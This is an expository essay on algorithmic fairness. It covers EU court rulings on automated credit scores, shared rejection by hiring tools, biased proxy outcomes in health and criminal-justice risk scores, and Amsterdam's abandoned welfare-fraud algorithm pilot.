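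People can have this capacity and fail to use it. Alex Albright found, in research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. A defendant who would have gone free under the recommendation gains little from the judge's capacity for moral reflection. Eggert's argument seems stronger for decisions that are themselves moral judgments, such as how much punishment a crime deserves, than for decisions that depend on a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay.

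The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues for caution about automation on procedural grounds, because some decisions require a chance to challenge the result and be heard. A defendant can tell a judge things that no questionnaire covers. But having a human sign the decision does not guarantee such a hearing. A judge who doesn't know what a score includes cannot tell whether it already reflects a juvenile record, and may count that record twice.

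### Two European rulings on credit scores

European law holds automated decisions to some of the standards that people expect of human ones. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* lists human oversight and the right to an explanation among them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved," a phrase whose meaning lawyers long disputed.

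The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the dispute in two cases about credit scores. In the first, *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could escape the rules, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

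In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

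The ruling goes further than Vredenburgh's proposal in one respect, because the explanation must connect the rules to the customer's own data. But it requires less justification of the rules themselves, since the customer might learn that a different address would have produced a better score without learning why an address should matter.

### Equally accurate models, different people

Developers can often fit many models to the same data with nearly the same accuracy, and these models may disagree about particular people. A person whom one model rejects may owe that result to little more than the developer's choice between equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lender whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The lender's model learns to reject Jamilas, including a new applicant who would repay. (If the name stood in for race,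 there would be a further objection.)

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that this arbitrariness does not by itself wrong Jamila. A lender that rejects good customers pursues its profits badly, but it has no duty to her to pursue them well. Behrends and colleagues' duties of consideration would presumably give her a complaint even against a single lender. For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem begins when every lender uses the same model, or when different models learn the same accidental pattern from shared data, because Jamila then cannot borrow from anyone. They think the wrong lies in this exclusion, so even a model that served each lender's interests well would need a stronger justification if it shut someone out everywhere.

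Suppose ten employers use screening tools that each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten.

| | Ten independent tools | Ten copies of one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rejections | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten accept | 11% | 80% |
| Chance that all ten reject | About 1 in 10 million | 20% |

The last figure for independent tools is 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both columns. Out of a million qualified applicants, the copies would shut out 200,000 completely, while the independent tools would probably shut out nobody.

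A shared tool might also be more accurate. Ten copies that wrongly rejected only 5 percent would reduce the average from 2 wrong rejections to 0.5, but they would still shut out one qualified person in twenty. Someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes should prefer them, but not someone who cares most about exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with single-crop farming, but finds that relying on several algorithms is better on informational grounds, provided that each is as good as the one they replace.

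Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers themselves can lose by sharing a tool, even one that is more accurate for each of them alone. For example, two firms might each hire one person, in turn, from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's own reviewers have an independent 50 percent chance of ranking that candidate first. A shared algorithm ranks the candidate first 60 percent of the time and near the bottom otherwise. With separate reviewers, one of the firms hires the candidate 75 percent of the time. With the algorithm, one of them does so only 60 percent of the time, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake.

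### Shared rejection in practice

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that many employers buy their tools from the same suppliers because few have the resources to build their own. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early study of the effects using benchmark data, found that sharing training data reliably made the same people receive bad outcomes from different models. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Adapting the same large pretrained model to different tasks gave mixed results.

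In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured shared rejection in tools that employers were using. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, covering about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants.

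Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more shared rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so models with similar weights scored the same performance repeatedly. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant to two of them received the same evaluation twice.

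For comparison, the team examined an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Shared rejection there was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The contrast is only suggestive, because the fictitious applicants had résumés designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even careful employers working separately would tend to reject the same unsuitable people. The pymetrics data show that rejections were shared, but not how many were mistaken, because they don't include how well anyone would have done the job.

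The team also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the team then simulated applications to a plausible range of positions. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only pass the application on to a recruiter.

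Shared rejection may also affect some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in large language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across the job market. Discrimination varies widely among human employers, so an applicant whom one treats unfairly may do better elsewhere. If employers all adopted similar models, much of that variation would disappear.

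### Drawing lots between models

Creel and Hellman propose using randomness to make it less likely that every employer rejects the same person. Suppose ten of a thousand applicants are qualified. One model recommends all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate one recommends all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If employers choose between the models at random for each application, his chance of being rejected ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, and so is Alice's. The employers lose no accuracy, and a good model has recommended each person they interview.

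The lottery helps only people about whom the models disagree. In the example of the ten employers, suppose all the available models wrongly reject the same 10 percent of qualified applicants, and each also wrongly rejects another 10 percent, who differ from model to model. Drawing lots would spread the second kind of mistake among applicants, but every employer would still reject the first group. Helping that group would take different data or a different kind of assessment.

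Drawing lots is also harder to justify for courts than for employers. A defendant who went to jail because the harsher model was drawn would have a strong complaint. Jorgensen's idea of resilience suggests a better response when two equally good models disagree about someone. The court would treat the disagreement as a sign that the evidence is too fragile, and either look for more evidence or release the person.

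### The case against deciding by prediction

All of these remedies keep prediction as the basis of the decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) question whether it should be. They studied eight consequential systems, including COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that such systems fail by the standards used to justify them, which are accuracy, efficiency and fairness, and that redesign does not easily fix them. For example, an official can have a good forecast and still not know which action would help. Social outcomes are hard to predict however much data a developer collects. Proper appeals require staff and time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. They conclude that equal performance across groups cannot make a system legitimate,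 and that developers must show that their system does no harm.

The main reply is that the alternative may be worse. A county that abandons COMPAS still has to decide who goes home, and might return to a judge's hunches or a fixed bail amount for each charge. Broward County adopted the tool to find people it could safely release, so dropping it could mean more people in jail. This is a good reason to compare a tool with what would actually replace it, but not to presume that the tool is better. If an untrained person given a handful of facts can match COMPAS, a short public rule about prior convictions might do nearly as well, and a defendant could read it and dispute it.

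An agency also does not always have to choose among people. A county that texts every defendant a reminder before the court date does not need to predict who will forget it.

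## Whether the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict

An agency that does make predictions has to check them against something, usually whatever is in its files. Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, and equalized odds sorts people by recorded outcome before counting the mistakes. If the record is skewed between groups, a tool can pass either test and still be wrong about what people did or need. (Accurate records of an unjust society raise a separate objection.)

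Three faults can skew the record. First, a developer may predict a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as the cost of care instead of illness, or arrest instead of crime. Second, the same conduct may be recorded more often for one group than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from former bosses, who may call a woman unreliable for absences they would excuse in a man. Third, some outcomes may be missing. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

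### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose two new groups, C and D, have 1,000 members each. In each group, 400 people are higher-risk, and 60 percent of them commit an offense within two years. The other 600 are lower-risk, and 10 percent of them do. The true base rate is therefore 30 percent in both groups. Police record 80 percent of the offenders in C and 50 percent of those in D, and never record anyone who did not offend, so the recorded base rates are 24 percent in C and 15 percent in D.

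A score calibrated to these records would be 0.48 for higher-risk people in C and 0.30 for equally dangerous people in D. A court that jails everyone who scores above 0.4 would jail 400 people in C and nobody in D. An auditor who compared the scores with the records would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the court flags the 400 higher-risk people in both groups. The table compares those flags with the records and with what people actually did.

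| | C, by the records | D, by the records | C, by conduct | D, by conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 24% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 27.4% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The rule treats the groups identically when judged by conduct, but the records make it look too harsh on D, so an auditor might advise the court to flag fewer people there. The records give the correct false negative rate, but no other correct rate, because police in this example record a random share of each group's offenders. The false negative rate would also be wrong if police watched flagged people more closely.

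The conflict between fairness criteria is also an artifact of the records here. The groups offend at the same rate, so a tool can meet both criteria when they are measured against actual conduct. The theorem applies to the records only because police miss more offenses in D, which makes the recorded rates differ.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health care provides a well-documented case of a substitute outcome. Hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to select patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The study covers 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, using their scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.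 The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the year without using race, and the hospital automatically identified the top 3 percent for its program.

The score was roughly calibrated for both races as a forecast of cost. In the top 5 percent, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poor transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

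To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No real tool could do quite this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, so the team also trained new models that differed only in their target variable.

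| Target variable | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict. The last model is less accurate than the first if the program is meant to find high-cost patients, but not if it is meant to find sick ones.

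The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to build a better target into a later version. Their original figures describe a tool from the mid-2010s, and hospitals today may be using something different.

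Counts of chronic conditions leave out any that a doctor hasn't diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

The gap between conduct and records is easiest to see for drug offenses. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 percent of drug arrests. Risk tools also use past arrests to compute scores, so unequal recording can distort both the prediction and the test of its accuracy.

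Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure the effect. They calculated four risk scores, three American and one British, for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. On a 100-point scale, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. This apparently small difference may be misleading, because people with similar arrest records may not have committed similar numbers of crimes.

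Zilka and colleagues therefore estimated the missing offenses. National surveys ask people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and ask victims about other crimes and whether an arrest followed. Dividing a group's arrests by the share of its offenses that lead to arrest gives an estimate of its total offenses. After adding simulated offenses to people's records and matching them again, the team found a gap of 4.5 to 11.0 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the team applied national arrest rates to one county and could not know which individuals had committed the extra offenses. But the results show that a comparison based on arrests can hide most of a disparity.

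Giving a model more information about people can make this problem worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used neighborhood. They trained both to predict future arrests, then tested them on simulated future crimes. Consider two people with the same number of arrests, one from a heavily policed neighborhood and one from a lightly policed one. The second has probably committed more offenses, because police catch fewer of them there. But the first may still be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model trained on arrests will use neighborhood to give the first person a higher score, even though the second is probably more dangerous.

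*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that a developer does better to leave a variable out if, given the other variables, its correlation with the true outcome has the opposite sign from its correlation with the recorded one. Checking this for a real tool requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer lacks. Still, this result qualifies the earlier finding that richer data make fairness criteria easier to combine, because that finding holds for the outcome the tool predicts, which may not be the one that matters.

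### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect record of crime would not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Zilka and colleagues note that critics object to this limit, since developers can evaluate risk tools only on people whom courts released. A fair tool can look unfair when it is evaluated only on this group.

In the two-group example, 600 members of A score 0.7, and 420 of them would reoffend if released. Suppose a judge interviews all 600 and jails the 300 who seem most dangerous, 270 of whom would have reoffended. Of the 300 released, 150 reoffend. In B, the judge releases at random 100 of the 200 people who score 0.7, and 70 reoffend. An auditor who sees only released people will conclude that a score of 0.7 means a risk of 50 percent in A and 70 percent in B, although the score is calibrated in both groups.

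If a developer used these data to correct the tool, high scorers in A would get a score of 0.5. A court that then dropped the interviews and jailed everyone scoring above 0.6 would release all 600, including the 300 whose risk is 90 percent.

Employers have the same difficulty. When pymetrics built its hiring tools, for example, it had no information about how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

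### What fairness costs in criminal justice

Faults in the record also affect the dispute over whether meeting common fairness criteria reduces public safety. Sam Corbett-Davies and his coauthors argued that it does, because a tool constrained to meet them releases more people who go on to commit crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, replies that this loss is in accuracy at predicting arrests, not crimes.

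The article uses 60,789 COMPAS scores to estimate that Black people received scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people of other races. The variables listed in its appendix include age, sex and custody status but no count of prior offenses, so the people compared may not have similar criminal histories. A standard model trained on these data widened the gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

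Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted the model to satisfy statistical parity. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 52.5 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. Accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, because this dataset does not show who was arrested again. If those ratings are biased, the lower accuracy may be an improvement.

A smaller dataset does include new arrests. The table adds up the article's counts for 1,244 people, in two separate comparisons. (The article treats a low-risk rating as the "positive" result, so what its tables call false positives are missed re-arrests.)

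| | Wrong flags | Missed re-arrests | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison, no constraint | 90 | 231 | 321 |
| First comparison, statistical parity | 3 | 421 | 424 |
| Second comparison, no constraint | 141 | 151 | 292 |
| Second comparison, equalized odds | 39 | 261 | 300 |

The model with statistical parity rated about 98 percent of both groups low risk. It was right about 66 percent of people, while a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 65 percent. Equalized odds added only eight mistakes in total, which supports the article's claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy much. But it produced 102 fewer wrong flags and 110 more missed re-arrests, a bad trade for anyone who thinks a missed re-arrest is much worse than a wrong flag. It also didn't equalize the errors when checked against re-arrest, since the false negative rate was still 51 percent for Black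 people and 72 percent for others.

The article mainly argues that these missed re-arrests do not necessarily harm society. Arrests overstate how much more often Black people offend, so a constraint that counteracts this may bring predictions closer to the truth, though the article acknowledges that the correction could go too far. In the example of groups C and D, whether the argument holds depends on how the court achieves parity.

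| People flagged | Mistakes by the records | Mistakes by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people in C only | 406 | 520 |
| Higher-risk people in both groups | 566 | 440 |
| Nobody | 390 | 600 |

The first row is the rule that follows from scores calibrated to the records. Also flagging equally dangerous people in D achieves parity and reduces real mistakes, though it appears to increase them. Releasing everyone also achieves parity, but it increases real mistakes while appearing to reduce them. The article's parity model flagged almost nobody, so it is closer to the last row.

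Even when recording is unequal, the recorded offenses may still have happened. If police catch more offenders in C, a court that releases them still exposes people to their crimes, however many offenders in D go uncaught. The argument is stronger when police arrest innocent people, or when an arrest for drug possession counts against someone in a prediction meant to be about violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, no one can prove from the usual accuracy figures that fairness makes the public less safe, and the article cannot prove that it doesn't. The accuracy identity doesn't settle the question either, because it also measures error against the recorded outcome.

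The same ambiguity affects a mortgage study that the article describes. A model learned to imitate lenders' past decisions, and a fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 3 points. Accuracy here meant agreement with the lenders' past decisions, so it does not show how many of the newly approved applicants would have repaid.

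How much accuracy is lost by applying a fairness criterion also depends on how strictly a court applies it. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) argue that tolerating small differences in false negative rates between groups can make predictions more accurate. They too measure accuracy against the available data, which they acknowledge may be biased.

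### The case for using imperfect records

Some outcomes are well recorded. A lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, and a court knows who missed a hearing. For crime, defenders of risk tools often recommend predicting arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial makeup of the people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys.

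Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this defense using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offense | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
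| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

If these figures are right, arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by Black people relative to white people, whereas drug arrests overstate it. A court that assumed all arrest data were skewed the same way could adjust its scores in the wrong direction.

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes occurred. In Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders were Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent of the offenders were Black, 54 percent did. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or that people with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. They also cite Lantz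 and Wenger, who found that when Black and white people offended together, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested. The findings are compatible, since police could neglect crimes in Black neighborhoods and still be quicker to arrest a Black suspect than a white one at the same scene.

Violent arrests are a better target than all arrests for some purposes, but they are not a neutral one. The data leave out crimes that nobody reported. Arrest rates also vary so much by offense that a tool trained on arrests could badly underestimate reoffending by sex offenders. And violent re-arrests are relatively rare, so developers have fewer examples to learn from.

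Another defense is that people who decide without a tool rely on the same records. A judge who discards the COMPAS score still reads the arrest history. The hospital study suggests that human review may not correct much. Doctors there could consider a patient's circumstances before enrolling them, and 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2 percent if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. These figures show that a better prediction target can do more than either the old tool or its reviewers.

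### Finding out what the records miss

The most direct way to test a recorded outcome is to compare it with an independent measure. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the health score was flawed because the hospital had laboratory results as well as bills. Courts have no measure as good. Surveys of victims and offenders can help estimate how far scores are skewed between groups, as in Harris County, but they cannot be used to correct an individual defendant's file.

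Researchers can also measure how often the same conduct leads to a record in different groups or places. In the example of C and D, if an auditor learned that police record 80 percent of offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other, they could divide the recorded rates by those shares. For higher-risk people, 0.48/0.8 and 0.30/0.5 both give the true rate of 60 percent. This assumes that police are equally likely to record every offender within a group, which is doubtful if they concentrate on certain streets or on people they already know.

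For missing outcomes, the best evidence comes from random assignment. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose a strict judge releases 300 of 600 high scorers and 150 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 400 of 600 similar people and 240 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 100 more, those 100 account for the 90 additional reoffenders. Their risk is therefore 90 percent, which researchers could not have learned from the strict judge's cases alone. This method can't measure the risk of defendants whom every judge jails, and if the court counts reoffending by arrests, any errors or bias in the arrests will also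 affect the estimates.

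## Whether a score that passes its tests is fair in use

A tool can predict a well-recorded outcome, pass a fairness test on past data, and still treat people unfairly once an agency starts using it. New applicants may differ from the people in the records, and officials may follow the score for some people but override it for others. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications is the best-documented case, because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people involved. The Dutch newspaper Trouw published *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* from the same investigation.

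### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and they can delay money that people urgently need. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. An internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

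The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular variables. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the application.

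The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy," a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The data covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these files had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

### The choice of criterion

The city decided to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear the same share of that harm. It rejected equal positive predictive value because it thought that criterion was mainly about the efficiency of the predictions. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model, from which one can work out the base rates:

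| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

The pattern is the same as with COMPAS. Flags were somewhat more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged.

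The city's criterion, the false positive share, makes this gap look smaller. The share equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate, so a group with many real errors can have a modest share and a high rate. In the two-group example, the shares are 18 percent in A and 6 percent in B. If the user reduced A's share to 6 percent, a member of A without the outcome would still have a 12 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 8.6 percent in B. The share is easier to calculate, however, because an agency needs to follow up only the people it flagged. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the others had done nothing wrong.

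### Correcting the first model

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

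The city then tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before adopting a tool. Their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

The two patterns may be connected. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants make equally many errors, but caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. Suppose they investigate 150 Dutch and 125 non-Dutch applicants and find 75 errors in each group. The error rate in the files would then be 50 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, and a model trained on those files could learn to give higher risk scores to people with traits common among non-Dutch applicants. The base rates in the table are consistent with this explanation, but also with a real difference in how often the two groups make errors.

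To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among files labeled investigation worthy, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other files. In the two-group example, a standard version of this method would multiply the weights of A's files by 0.8 if the outcome occurred and 1.2 if it did not, and those of B's files by 1.33 and 0.86. Both groups would then have a weighted base rate of 40 percent. If the model did not use group membership, its scores would move from 0.7 and 0.2 to about 0.66 and 0.23, so nobody's flag would change at a threshold of 0.5. Reweighting has more effect when a variable predicts the outcome mainly because it is more common in one group.

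After Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality alone, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in positive predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect from the impossibility results. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

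### The objections of welfare recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. But in March 2022, after three meetings, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the project. According to the city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to use age as a risk factor, objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and thought the tool used too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.

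The council wrote in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a tool caught 80 percent of those and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 97, so about four in five flags would be mistaken. Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, so the share of its flags that were mistaken could have been lower. Equalizing the mistakes across groups would not answer the objection that there are too many of them.

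The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, warned that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, just before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing them rather than asking them.

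### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city said in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

The results did not support this. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, reversing the bias of the first version. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a comparison the city had not made. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. In its more favorable summary, the city says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the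 analysis of bias was inconclusive.

These accounts are hard to reconcile because the pilot lacked a clear comparison between the model and caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications, but gives no figures comparing the human's results with the model's by group.

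In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. In April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project. The city roughly estimated that it had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Chance, or different applicants

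The published accounts do not say how many people of each sex applied, so it is unclear how easily chance could explain why the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Suppose there were 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 9 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women. If it were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the figures were 18 and 22 percent, chance would do so about one time in twenty. The journalists also compared applicants on eight characteristics. With eight independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference where none exists is about one in three. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to doubt that its correction had worked, but only weak evidence that the model was now biased against women.

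The rise in investigations is easier to explain, because a score learned from files in which half the people have the outcome is too high for a population in which few do. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7 percent of live applications had merited investigation, and those that did and did not merit it otherwise looked as they did in the training data, the real odds would have been 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.1 to 1. A person scored 0.56 would then have had a 9 percent chance of meriting investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

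Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold is harder to connect to the reversal of the bias, because lowering a threshold produces more wrong flags in every group. It could still change which group has more of them if many members of one group score just above the lowered threshold. Whether a flag counted as wrong also depended on the judgment of the employees who checked it, and they may have excused some people's errors more readily than others'.

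Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports her, and suggests that even a few months of use may not be enough to tell.

### How judges use recommendations

An official's response to a score can introduce unfairness that no test of the score would detect. Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same risk, but a judge jails 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones anyway.

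In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low and moderate scores, though judges could depart from it. Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants.

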